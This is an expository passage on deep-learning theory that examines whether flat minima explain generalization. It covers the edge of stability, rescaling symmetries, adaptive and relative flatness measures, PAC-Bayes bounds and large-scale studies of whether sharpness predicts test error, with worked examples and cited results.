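Suppose someone trains the same network at ten learning rates and plots final curvature against test error. If high learning rates reduce both, the flattest networks will have the lowest test error, even if flatness does not affect it. Batch size can create the same pattern, because small batches also reduce curvature and often reduce test error when other hyperparameters are not retuned.

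Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, looked for cases in which flatness and generalization do not improve together. They trained VGG networks without batch normalization on CIFAR-10 until each reached 99% training accuracy. With batches of 100, higher learning rates gave a smaller largest Hessian eigenvalue and better test accuracy, as the flatness explanation predicts. With batches of 5,000, higher learning rates also lowered the eigenvalue, which stayed close to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, but test accuracy leveled off. Some small-batch networks had much higher test accuracy than large-batch networks with nearly the same largest eigenvalue.

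They also raised the batch size and the learning rate together, for example from a batch of 100 at a rate of 0.005 to a batch of 500 at 0.025. Test accuracy stayed about the same while the largest eigenvalue fell. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, gave another counterexample on Fashion-MNIST, a data set of clothing images. Switching off 70% of units led to a smaller eigenvalue but worse accuracy than switching off 10%. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which penalizes sharpness directly, lowered the eigenvalue at both batch sizes but improved accuracy only at the small one.

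Batch normalization improved accuracy at high learning rates while leaving the eigenvalue about the same. With batch normalization, high learning rates and SAM both helped large-batch training too. So the benefit of a high learning rate at large batch sizes depends on the architecture, although the limit on curvature does not.

*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) had earlier found a similar mismatch. Larger batches gave larger top eigenvalues, as Keskar and colleagues would expect, but regularized networks had larger top eigenvalues than unregularized ones and still generalized better. The link between noise and curvature has held up better. *An Empirical Study of Large-Batch Stochastic Gradient Descent with Structured Covariance Noise* (2019) found that adding noise to large-batch training consistently lowered the top eigenvalue, sometimes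 to the small-batch level.

These experiments show that a lower maximum Hessian eigenvalue is neither necessary nor sufficient for better accuracy, which is enough to reject the simple version of the sharp-minima explanation. They cannot prove that flatness never helps, because none of them changes curvature alone. Kaur and colleagues also measured only this eigenvalue, and they note that the Hessian trace might behave differently.

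### Do instabilities help?

In a 2024 paper, Wang and Roberts argue that crossing the stability limit is itself good for a network. They trained 120 small VGG networks with full-batch gradient descent on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using learning rates from very low to the point of divergence. Average accuracy on held-out images was nearly constant below the stability limit, rose sharply above it, and fell again as training approached divergence. These networks used a form of batch normalization, so the result is compatible with that of Kaur and colleagues.

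On the full data set, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 3.2 increased one network's accuracy from 67.09% to 73.56%. For another network, trained on a fixed set of altered copies of the images, it increased accuracy from 83.66% to 87.32%. Wang and Roberts present this as matching the full-batch results of Geiping and colleagues without explicit regularization. That seems too generous, because Hoffer and colleagues had reached 93.07% on the same task with a deeper network.

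Wang and Roberts (2025), in *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent*, argue that instability rotates the steepest directions of a deep network's loss surface, which lets training explore other directions and reach flatter regions. They followed one small network through a full cycle of instability. The largest Hessian eigenvalue crossed 2/η at epoch 131, the oscillations grew, curvature dropped suddenly around epoch 149, and training was stable again by epoch 154. The steepest directions rotated during the instability. In a model with two multiplied weights, they show that stable training turns the steepest direction toward the more sensitive weight, while unstable training turns it away. The factor 1 − η²r² in the example above is part of this calculation.

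They tested part of this by intervening in training. Blocking movement along directions with curvature above the limit restored stability, and allowing movement only along those directions caused instability. This is good evidence that overshooting causes the instabilities. The claim that rotation ends them is still a conjecture, and too high a learning rate makes training diverge despite the rotation.

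The evidence that flatness itself improves accuracy is weaker. In an appendix to the 2024 paper, Wang and Roberts controlled for the learning rate and varied the initial weights. Sharpness then sometimes failed to distinguish between models, and they concluded that it may not cause generalization. This is what one would expect if the learning rate affects both flatness and accuracy. The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions*, which announced the journal version in 2026, describes flatter regions only as "associated with" better performance, which fits the evidence better than a causal claim would.

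### When SGD prefers sharp minima

Keskar and colleagues assumed that minibatch noise favors flat minima. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) show that whether it does depends on the data. They study deep linear networks trained on labels with random noise. Each layer of these networks only multiplies its input by a matrix. Such a network has infinitely many minima that compute the same function on the training inputs, and some are arbitrarily sharp.

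"On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent" treats SGD with a small learning rate η as minimizing the ordinary loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the minibatch gradient. At a minimum of the ordinary loss, the full gradient is zero, but minibatch gradients still fluctuate because the labels are noisy. SGD is therefore biased toward minima where these gradients fluctuate least.

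The minima that SGD selects need not be the flattest. The Hessian trace, used here to measure sharpness, is the sum of how strongly each output responds to changes in the weights. The size of the fluctuations is the same sum, but with each output weighted by the noise in its labels. When all outputs are equally noisy, the two quantities are proportional and SGD selects the flattest minimum. It selects a sharper one when some outputs are noisier than others.

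In one example, a two-layer network copies two independent inputs of unit variance to two outputs, and the label noise on the second output has ten times the standard deviation of the noise on the first. The flattest minimum has a Hessian trace of 8, but the formula of Xu and colleagues gives 18.7 for the minimum that SGD selects. The difference comes mostly from the first output, which has less label noise. Its first-layer weight is about 0.38 and its second-layer weight about 2.67, compared with 1 for both at the flattest minimum. The large second-layer weight amplifies only the first output's label noise, whereas a large first-layer weight would also amplify the noise from the second output. SGD therefore makes the weights unequal, which increases the curvature.

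Fully connected, recurrent and transformer networks also tended to reach sharper solutions as label noise became more unequal. In a linear network, switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent stopped the rise in sharpness, which confirms that minibatch noise was causing it. Xu and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in language models, because words like "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs.

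Their theory covers only small learning rates, so it cannot explain the edge of stability. They note that SGD might stop favoring sharp minima at high learning rates. The theory also makes no prediction about test error.

### Toward a theory of training dynamics

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that results like these are the beginnings of a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of how networks change during training. They expect it to predict coarse quantities such as loss and curvature, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. Their evidence includes solvable models, such as deep linear networks, and simple empirical laws, which they compare to the laws of Kepler and Hooke. They count the edge of stability among these empirical laws. They also describe the learning rate as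 a form of sharpness regularization.

Jeremy Cohen, who led the 2021 study, also contributed to the paper, so its praise for the edge of stability is not independent. But the edge of stability does meet the paper's own standard of making quantitative predictions that simple experiments can check. Anyone who knows the learning rate can calculate the limit on curvature before full-batch training begins. No comparable formula predicts test error from curvature. Simon and colleagues concede that theory still plays little part in everyday deep learning, though they hope it will eventually reduce trial and error and give AI safety work a firmer foundation.

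At the edge of stability, raising the learning rate lowers curvature without adding computation per step, and it often improves accuracy. A fair test of a training method that targets flat minima should therefore compare it with ordinary training at a well-tuned learning rate.

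## Rescaled networks: the same function with a different sharpness

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that, under most of the usual definitions of sharpness, a trained network's weights can be changed to make it arbitrarily sharp without changing any of its outputs. Sharpness under those definitions is therefore a poor explanation of test error.

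### Multiplying one layer and dividing the next

Many networks pass the value of each hidden unit through a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. So multiplying the weights leading into a hidden layer by α and dividing the weights leading out of it by α does not change the network's output.

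Take the network f(x) = w₂·relu(w₁x), with one training example, x = y = 1, and the loss ½(f(x) − y)². When w₁ is positive, this loss is the same as that of the two-weight network in the previous sections, and the largest Hessian eigenvalue at a minimum is w₁² + w₂². This eigenvalue is 2 at (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1). Rescaling with α = 10 moves the weights to (10, 0.1) and raises the eigenvalue to 100.01. The two networks give the same output for every x, so they have the same error on any test set.

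In a larger network, the rescaling divides the curvature for the first layer's weights by α² and multiplies it for the second layer's weights by α². A very large or very small α therefore makes the largest eigenvalue and the trace arbitrarily large. Rescaling also undermines definitions of a wide valley that tolerate a few steep directions. Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling a deep network can make all the nonzero eigenvalues large at once, except for at most n of them, where n is the number of weights in the smallest layer.

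The largest rise in loss within a fixed radius has the same problem. With a radius of 0.1, the loss around (1, 1) rises by at most about 0.01. Around (10, 0.1), the same radius includes (10, 0), where the network outputs zero and the loss is 0.5.

Dinh and colleagues also considered the volume of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays low, which is how they read Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition. This volume is infinite for every minimum, so the measure rates them all as equally flat. In the example, the region is a strip along the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Its area between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 10 equals its area between 10 and 100, and every further tenfold range adds the same amount. The only definition they examined and could not show to fail was a variant from Keskar and colleagues that searches for the worst rise in loss within a random subspace of the weights.

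Their second argument relies on changing the coordinates used to describe the weights. If training adjusts a number v with w = 10v, the curvature with respect to v is 100 times the curvature with respect to w. Weight normalization expresses each weight vector as a separate length times a direction v/‖v‖. Changing the length of v leaves the network unchanged, but the loss as a function of v becomes flatter when v is longer and sharper when v is shorter.

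### What the construction leaves standing

Dinh and colleagues found sharp minima that generalize, which rules out the claim that a network must be flat to generalize. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* points out that they did not find flat minima that generalize badly, so flatness might still be enough. The overconfident networks in that paper are a counterexample to this possibility, and *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs others for convex losses, where flat minima generalize badly and sharp ones perfectly.

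Rescaling can always make a ReLU network sharper, but it cannot flatten one indefinitely. In the example, w₁² + w₂² is never below 2 on the curve of minima. If the curvatures of two layers sum to T₁ and T₂ respectively, rescaling by α changes the trace to T₁/α² + α²T₂, which is at least 2√(T₁T₂). Rescaling therefore cannot make the network look flat if this lower bound is large. This argument does not cover weight normalization, under which rescaling can make the same network arbitrarily flat.

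Another reply is that SGD does not end up at such lopsided points. With a learning rate of 0.1, full-batch gradient descent can settle only where the largest eigenvalue is below 20, so it would leave (10, 0.1). But it could settle anywhere on the curve with w₁ between about 0.22 and 4.47, where the eigenvalue ranges from 2 to almost 20, so identical functions could still differ almost tenfold in sharpness.

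*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) replies that the gradient also changes under rescaling, so the same objection would count against gradient-based training. This defense is weaker than it seems, because an optimizer only has to make progress from its current weights, while a predictor of test error has to give equal scores to networks with equal test error.

The objection is also weak when the goal is robustness to changes in the weights. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight raises the average loss by about 0.0001 at (1, 1) and by 0.005 at (10, 0.1), so the second network is more fragile even though it computes the same function.

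### Scaling the perturbation to the weights

Ordinary training does produce misleading differences in scale. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2018) trained a nine-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and 8,192, and plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions. Without weight decay, the small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one narrow, with test errors of 7.37% and 11.07%. With weight decay, the large-batch solution looked considerably flatter than the small-batch one but still had the higher test error, 10.19% against 6.0%.

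Weight decay shrinks the weights at every update, and training with small batches made 64 times as many updates per epoch, so the small-batch network ended up with smaller weights. Batch normalization cancels the scale of the weights, so the shrinking did not affect the outputs. But a change of fixed size is a larger fraction of a small weight, so the loss looked steeper around the smaller weights.

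Li and colleagues corrected for this with filter normalization. They draw a random number for each weight and group these numbers by filter, the set of weights that produces one unit or channel. They then rescale each group to the length of the matching filter in the trained network, and plot the loss along the resulting direction. In the two-weight example, each weight is its own filter. Moving a distance t in a direction that raises both weights takes (10, 0.1) to (10 + 10t, 0.1 + 0.1t). The output is then (1 + t)², the same as when starting from (1, 1).

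After this correction, the large-batch minima still looked sharper than the small-batch ones in both experiments, but not dramatically so. The plots also showed a smooth loss surface around a 56-layer residual network with a test error of 5.89%. Without its skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, the same network had a chaotic loss surface and an error of 13.31%. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because Li and colleagues made them by eye and removing skip connections changes much more than flatness. Curvature in a random direction is also a weighted average over all the Hessian's eigenvalues, so a plot can easily hide a few very steep directions.

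Filter normalization exactly cancels the rescaling of a whole layer, but only partly cancels the rescaling of a single hidden unit. When a single unit is rescaled, the compensating change affects only one weight in each filter of the next layer, so the filter's length does not change in proportion to that weight.

*ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) measures changes relative to the size of each individual weight. Its adaptive sharpness is the largest rise in loss over all changes d for which the vector of ratios dᵢ/|wᵢ| has length at most ρ, so large weights can move further than small ones. For small ρ, this amounts to multiplying the Hessian's entry in row i and column j by |wᵢ||wⱼ| before computing an eigenvalue or trace.

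| Weights | Diagonal of the Hessian | Squared weights | Products | Trace of the Hessian | Adaptive trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0.01, 100 | 100, 0.01 | 1, 1 | 100.01 | 2 |

The largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian is also 2 at both points. Kwon and colleagues prove that adaptive sharpness stays the same under any rescaling of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged, including the rescaling of single units. Dividing by the norm of a whole layer would not give this invariance.

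Kwon and colleagues describe the sharpness measure of Keskar and colleagues as a special case of their own, which is only roughly true. Keskar and colleagues let each weight move by ε(|w| + 1), and since most weights in a network are much smaller than 1, this limit depends little on the weight's size. Kwon and colleagues also add a small constant to each weight's size, for stability, and so give up a little of the invariance. Without the constant, a weight of exactly zero could not move, and its curvature would not count. Invariance alone does not make a measure a good predictor of test error.

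### Symmetries beyond rescaling

*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) sets out two basic symmetries of a network with one hidden layer: rescaling a hidden unit and reordering the units. Both leave the network's function the same. Reordering also leaves the sharpness the same, because it only shuffles the rows and columns of the Hessian and doesn't change its eigenvalues.

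Transformers have a much larger family of symmetries. An attention head compares two positions in a text by computing a query vector for one and a key vector for the other, then taking their dot product. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix A, and all keys by the inverse of A's transpose, leaves every dot product unchanged. For a head with 64 dimensions, A has 4,096 free entries, while rescaling each dimension separately involves only 64 free numbers. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue that existing sharpness measures fail for transformers because they do not account for these symmetries.

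Adaptive sharpness corrects for rescaling, but the correction introduces a dependence on rotation that ordinary sharpness does not have. A tiny attention head shows this failure. Let the query weights be (a₁, a₂) and the key weights be (b₁, b₂), with loss ½(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − 1)². If both vectors are (1, 0), the adaptive trace is 2. Rotating both by 45 degrees, to about (0.71, 0.71), leaves their dot product unchanged but reduces the adaptive trace to 1. The ordinary trace is 2 in both cases.

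Da Silva and colleagues instead define sharpness on a quotient manifold, a space in which weight settings related by these symmetries count as one point, so moving between them covers no distance. *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Frechet Averages* (2026) extends their approach to averaging the weights of several models, where the same symmetries make a plain average misleading.

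*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) answers the argument about coordinates by multiplying the Hessian by the inverse of the metric, the rule that assigns a length to each change in the weights. With w = 10v, the curvature with respect to v is 100 times higher, but the squared length of a step in v is also 100 times greater, so the ratio is unchanged. The sharpness still depends on the choice of metric. With ordinary distance in the original weights, the sharpness in the example is still 2 at one point and 100.01 at the other. Adaptive sharpness in effect uses a metric that measures each change relative to the size of the weight.

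### Relative flatness

In *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021) derived a flatness measure from an argument about why flatness should matter, rather than from a list of symmetries. They look at a single layer, which multiplies a feature vector φ by a weight matrix W. As with the first layer and its inputs, changing the features from φ to φ + Aφ has the same effect as changing the weights from W to W + WA, so flatness with respect to these weight changes is robustness to the corresponding feature changes.

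Relative flatness, κ, is computed by multiplying the dot product of each pair of rows of W by the trace of the matching block of the Hessian, then summing over all pairs. A low κ means a flat minimum. If every feature vector moves by a fraction δ of its length in a random direction, the training loss at a minimum rises on average by about δ²κ/2m, where m is the number of features. In the two-weight example, κ is w₁²w₂² for either layer, which equals 1 at both points.

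Rescaling whole layers does not change the measure, and neither does rescaling single units, unless those units supply the features. Dividing each feature by its spread over the data removes this exception. If the chosen layer is the last one, symmetries inside attention heads do not affect the measure either, because they leave the features unchanged.

Petzka and colleagues link κ to performance on new data under two conditions. The training examples must represent the data distribution well in feature space, and the correct label must stay the same when the features change slightly. On synthetic data that violated the second condition, flatness no longer correlated with generalization. Across 110 minima of a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, κ correlated with the gap between training and test loss more strongly than the Hessian trace and three other measures did. But these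 minima were reached with different learning rates, batch sizes and optimizers, any of which could have affected both κ and the gap.

### Penalizing flatness

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, tried to settle the causal question by intervening. They began with grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and starts to do well on new data only much later, often suddenly. In a small transformer learning modular arithmetic, κ stayed high during memorization and fell sharply as generalization began, but this timing alone cannot show which caused which.

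Han and colleagues then trained networks on ordinary tasks, where grokking does not usually occur, and added a term to the loss that rewarded sharpness. The term reduced accuracy on held-out images from 78% to about 60% for a residual network on CIFAR-10, and from about 43% to 38% for a vision transformer on ImageNet-100. Two small language models, TinyBERT and DistilGPT2, lost 6 and 8 percentage points on a sentiment task. Training accuracy still approached 100%. When they removed the term partway through training, accuracy recovered to roughly normal, and they concluded that relative flatness is necessary for generalization.

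The recovery is less informative than it looks because they made other changes at the same time. On CIFAR-10, they raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, began lowering it on a schedule, and added weight decay.

The drop in accuracy also has another possible explanation. Instead of κ itself, they used an upper bound that is easy to compute,

‖W‖²‖φ‖²(1 − ‖p‖²),

where W is the last layer's weight matrix and p the list of predicted probabilities. The last factor is large when the network is uncertain. To keep training stable, they fixed the length of φ at 1 and capped the length of W at 50. With ten classes, the bound then cannot exceed 2,500 × 0.9 = 2,250, and the reported value was 2,210. On ImageNet-100, the maximum was 22,275 and the reported value 22,213. Values this close to the maximum require large weights and probabilities spread widely over the classes. The added term was therefore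 making the networks unconfident as well as sharp, and either effect could have reduced accuracy.

Han and colleagues' own checks also weaken the claim of necessity. When they cut the added term to a tenth of its main strength, their measure stayed high but accuracy was only slightly below 78%. When they capped the weights at 20, the measure also stayed high and accuracy was 75%. They note that encouraging flatter minima does not substantially improve generalization, and suggest that relative flatness may be more useful as a diagnostic than as a universal training target.

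### A valid bound can be a bad training target

*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, September 2026) identified a further problem with this upper bound. A classifier's last layer computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between them. Adding the same vector to every row of W shifts all the scores by the same amount, so the probabilities do not change. κ does not change either, but ‖W‖² does, and this changes the bound.

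Suppose there are two classes and a single feature equal to 1, and the rows of W are 1 and −1. The bound then equals κ, which is 0.42. Adding 10 to both rows makes them 11 and 9 and raises the bound to 42.4, but κ and every prediction stay the same.

The formula is still a valid upper bound, since it is never below κ. But a training target meant to change a property of the function a network computes has to meet a stricter requirement, which is that equivalent networks get equivalent updates. The formula does not meet it, because the part of the gradient that alters the predictions includes a factor of ‖W‖². Adjusting the strength of the added term for each network does not generally fix this. For three or more classes and one example with fixed features, Opazo proves that no pair of strengths makes the two updates agree, except for rare combinations of probabilities.

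Opazo tested this on 45 pairs of trained models. The two models in each pair made the same predictions, but shifting the rows of one had made its bound 100 times larger. The models were transformers trained on modular addition or multiplication, small networks trained on subtraction, and CIFAR-10 classifiers. After a single update that included the bound, the two models differed in every pair. The paired subtraction networks disagreed on 14.8% to 21.3% of their predictions. In the five CIFAR-10 networks trained end to end, the largest difference in a predicted probability was at least 0.99.

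Subtracting the average row from every row before computing ‖W‖ fixes this problem. The result is the smallest value of the bound among all equivalent versions of the layer, and it is still an upper bound on κ. With this change, the bound was the same for the paired models to within rounding error. The repaired bound is loose, though, at more than 100 times κ on the modular addition transformers.

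The factor of 100 was deliberate, and ordinary training produces much smaller shifts. In the five end-to-end networks, the original bound started 10% to 12% above the repaired one, and weight decay made the two converge. A standard convention that sets one class's row to zero doubles the bound on average. So the symmetry probably does not explain most of the accuracy that Han and colleagues' networks lost. But because of the symmetry, their added term rewarded growth in a part of the weights that has no effect on predictions. When Opazo left that part uncapped, it grew out of control in all five runs.

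Opazo's longer CIFAR-10 runs reproduced the main effect. With the original bound, accuracy was on average 10.6 percentage points lower than with ordinary training, and it rose by 11.9 points after the bound was removed and the optimizer settings were changed. None of the five runs showed both signs of grokking, because three memorized the training data without falling far enough behind on test accuracy, and the other two fell behind without memorizing. On modular addition, no run showed the required delay, although three had not generalized by the end of training. It is still unknown whether generalization needs low relative flatness.

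Walter and colleagues had also used this bound to build a robustness certificate, which gives a distance within which no change to an input can raise the loss by more than a set tolerance. Their proof assumes that the gradient for each example is zero at a minimum of the average loss, but only the average of those gradients has to be zero. Opazo's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, x = 1, two labeled 1 and one labeled 0. The average loss is lowest when the model gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, which leaves a nonzero gradient for every example. Moving x to 0.99 raises the loss for label 1 by 0.00232, more than 210 times what the formula allows. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the certificate gives a safe distance of 0.0299, yet this change of only 0.01 raises the loss by about 23 times the tolerance.

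Trained networks have the same problem. Across 10,240 pairs of a CIFAR-10 model and a test image, a safe distance based on curvature alone, with a tolerance of 0.1, failed for 24% of pairs. Opazo's corrected certificate restores the missing gradient term and replaces ‖W‖ with the largest distance between two rows, which stays the same when every row shifts by the same vector. The corrected certificate held in every test. It is nearly exact for tiny changes, but for changes of 1% of the feature vector's length it typically overstates the rise in loss by a factor of 38. It covers only changes to the features, and extending it to input changes requires a separate limit on how strongly the rest of the network can amplify them.

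## Large-scale tests of whether sharpness predicts test error

Starting in 2019, researchers tested whether sharpness, including the versions corrected for rescaling, predicts test error. They trained or collected hundreds or thousands of networks and ranked them by sharpness. Sharpness predicted test error well for small convolutional networks. It mostly failed for transformers, where the flatter networks sometimes had higher test error.

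### What a PAC-Bayes bound promises

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a network with randomly perturbed weights. Before seeing any data, one fixes a probability distribution P over the weights, called the prior. After training, one picks a second distribution Q, such as the trained weights plus Gaussian noise. In one standard form, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples:

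test error under Q ≤ training error under Q + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m].

Both errors are averages over the noise. KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q differs from P. If Q and P are both Gaussian with standard deviation σ for every weight, the divergence equals D²/(2σ²), where D is the distance between their centers.

Flatness matters because it allows a larger σ. A larger σ shrinks the KL term but raises the training error, which rises slowly at a flat minimum. Suppose there are 50,000 examples and D is 50. If a sharp minimum allows only σ = 0.1, the KL term is 125,000 and the square root is about 1.12, which makes the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If a flat minimum allows σ = 0.5, the KL term is 5,000 and the square root is about 0.22.

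An upper bound on error may rank networks in the wrong order. A network with a bound of 30% may have a true error of 15%, while one with a bound of 40% has a true error of 10%. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) gives a clearer example using the support vector machine, a linear classifier. One bound on its error grows with the length of its weight vector. Doubling the weights after training doubles the bound but changes no predictions. The length results from the interaction of data and algorithm, so it can correlate with error across ordinary training runs without causing it, and the same could be true of sharpness.

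Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on different numbers m of MNIST digits, one example per batch. Test error fell as 1/m^0.43, but two well-known bounds based on the size of the weights grew at least as fast as m^0.68. They blame uniform convergence, the technique behind nearly all such bounds, which requires training and test error to agree for every network the algorithm might produce, on every typical data set. In one example, a wide network learned to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and had a low test error. Moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label produces a data set with the same distribution as the original, yet the network misclassifies every point in it. A uniform convergence bound has to allow for such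 data sets, so it guarantees almost nothing about test error here. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds fail in their examples for the same reason. Their results limit what such proofs can explain, but sharpness could still track test error in practice.

### Ranking thousands of small networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested how well about 40 measures predict the gap between training and test error in convolutional networks. They chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width) and trained a network with each of the 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10. Repeat runs and a second data set, photographs of house numbers (SVHN), brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training every network at the same loss,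 because differences in training loss would otherwise have helped to predict the gap.

Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which is the share of pairs of networks the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. A measure can get a good τ just by tracking one hyperparameter. For example, a measure that reflected only a network's depth would score 0.362. They therefore added a stricter score, Ψ, which compares only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter and then averages the results over all seven hyperparameters. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on Ψ.

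| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Bound based on worst-case sharpness | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Variance of minibatch gradients at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Bound based on the largest singular value of each layer | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 percentage points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

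The best measure is based on how far the weights can move in the worst direction, in proportion to their own size, before training error reaches 10%. Its τ of 0.484 means it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly. It also correlated positively with the gap for each of the seven hyperparameters, including dropout, for which the table's two sharpness-based bounds had the wrong sign.

The hyperparameters alone predicted the generalization gap almost as well as sharpness did. When only the learning rate varied, sharpness scored 0.762, and the rule that a higher learning rate gives a smaller gap scored 0.733. For weight decay, sharpness scored 0.741 and the corresponding rule 0.735. For batch size, the rule scored higher than sharpness, 0.652 to 0.570. Jiang and colleagues also measured how much sharpness adds once up to two hyperparameters are known. In the least favorable case, sharpness removed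 5.4% of the remaining uncertainty about which of two networks had the smaller gap. This was the highest figure for any measure, and about the same as for the true gap with noise of 5 percentage points added.

### Failures hidden by averages

A measure can have a good average even if it is always wrong in one situation out of ten. Dziugaite and colleagues argued that a theory of generalization should not fail like this, and that researchers should look at the worst case. They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as two layers against three. With ten random seeds per setting, each pair gave 100 comparisons. They dropped pairs whose difference in error was within the noise, and recorded how often each of 24 measures was wrong about which setting had the higher error.

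Every measure had at least one pair of settings for which it was wrong every time. Judging measures by their worst pair is harsh, since a generally useful measure can easily fail on one of so many, so it is more informative to look at where the failures occurred. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but many failed in most cases when depth changed. A PAC-Bayes measure based on flatness did well when depth went from three layers to four and failed completely when it went from four to five, and nearly all its failures were on CIFAR-10. There was little to predict when width changed, because only 328 of 4,000 pairs differed by more than noise. Measures based on the size of the weights did better than the rest when the learning rate changed.

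Sharpness's failures to predict test error across networks of different depth or width matter for a theory of generalization, but much less for a training method. A method that targets flat minima chooses among points on one loss surface, and adding a layer creates a different surface.

### Transformers, fine-tuning and shifted data

Andriushchenko and colleagues made the test easier in this respect by comparing only networks with the same architecture and training examples. They distinguished the strong hypothesis that sharpness correlates highly with test error from the weak hypothesis that the flattest networks generalize well, even if some sharp ones do too.

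Their main measure was worst-case adaptive sharpness. They allowed each weight to change by at most 0.05% to 0.2% of its size, and computed the measure for the raw network and again after dividing the network's outputs by their spread across classes. The division keeps overconfident networks from looking flat merely because their outputs are large. A positive τ in the table means flatter networks had lower error.

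| Networks | Test data | τ, raw outputs | τ, rescaled outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | ImageNet | −0.42 | 0.08 |
| | ImageNet-A | −0.41 | −0.07 |
| 72 CLIP models, fine-tuned on ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| | ImageNet-A | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| 50 BERT models, fine-tuned on MNLI | MNLI | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| | HANS, word overlap | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| 200 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | −0.36 | 0.30 |
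| | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | −0.42 | 0.18 |
| 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | −0.68 | −0.20 |
| | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | −0.63 | −0.23 |

With 50 to 72 networks, chance alone can easily produce values up to about 0.2 in either direction.

The 56 vision transformers had test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, a wide enough range to test whether sharpness predicts error. With rescaled outputs, sharpness split them into two clusters according to whether training had randomly switched off units or layers, but the clusters did not differ consistently in test error. Average-case sharpness with rescaled outputs predicted test error better, with a τ of 0.42 to 0.46 on ImageNet and positive values on all the shifted test sets. But for transformers first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection, its τ was −0.11 to −0.25. Someone choosing a measure in advance would have had no reason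 to expect this difference.

CLIP is a model trained on a very large set of captioned images. The 72 CLIP models were the original and 71 versions fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, sharpness was a poor predictor of their error. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that many classifiers mislabel, the flatter models were clearly worse. They were also worse on artistic renditions, sketches and objects in unusual poses. The learning rate is probably the reason. Higher rates produced flatter models but also moved them further from CLIP's original features, which work better on shifted data. A high learning rate can therefore make flatness look helpful when networks are trained from scratch and harmful when they are fine-tuned.

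The BERT language models don't have this problem because they differed only in their random seed. They all did about equally well on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, so the near-zero correlation there is not surprising. But they differed widely on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words suggest the wrong answer, with accuracy on one part ranging from 5% to 55%. Worst-case sharpness did not predict which models did well on HANS. For one average-case measure, τ was −0.58 on the word-overlap part, meaning that flatter models tended to do worse.

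Andriushchenko and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 networks to check whether the earlier failures came from transformers, large data sets, or measuring sharpness too far from a minimum. They varied the learning rate, data augmentation, mixup (which blends pairs of training images) and the strength of SAM, and kept only networks with a training error of at most 1%. Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings, sharpness correlated strongly and positively with test error, but this correlation did not hold when all the groups were combined. For the vision transformers, τ was negative for all 48 combinations of sharpness definition and radius.

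These results count against both hypotheses, since sharpness did not reliably predict test error overall and the flattest networks were not consistently among the best. They do not rule out that changing one particular training recipe to find flatter minima would help. The ResNet groups are compatible with that, but the learning rate varied within each group and could have affected both sharpness and error.

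### The right measure depends on the data

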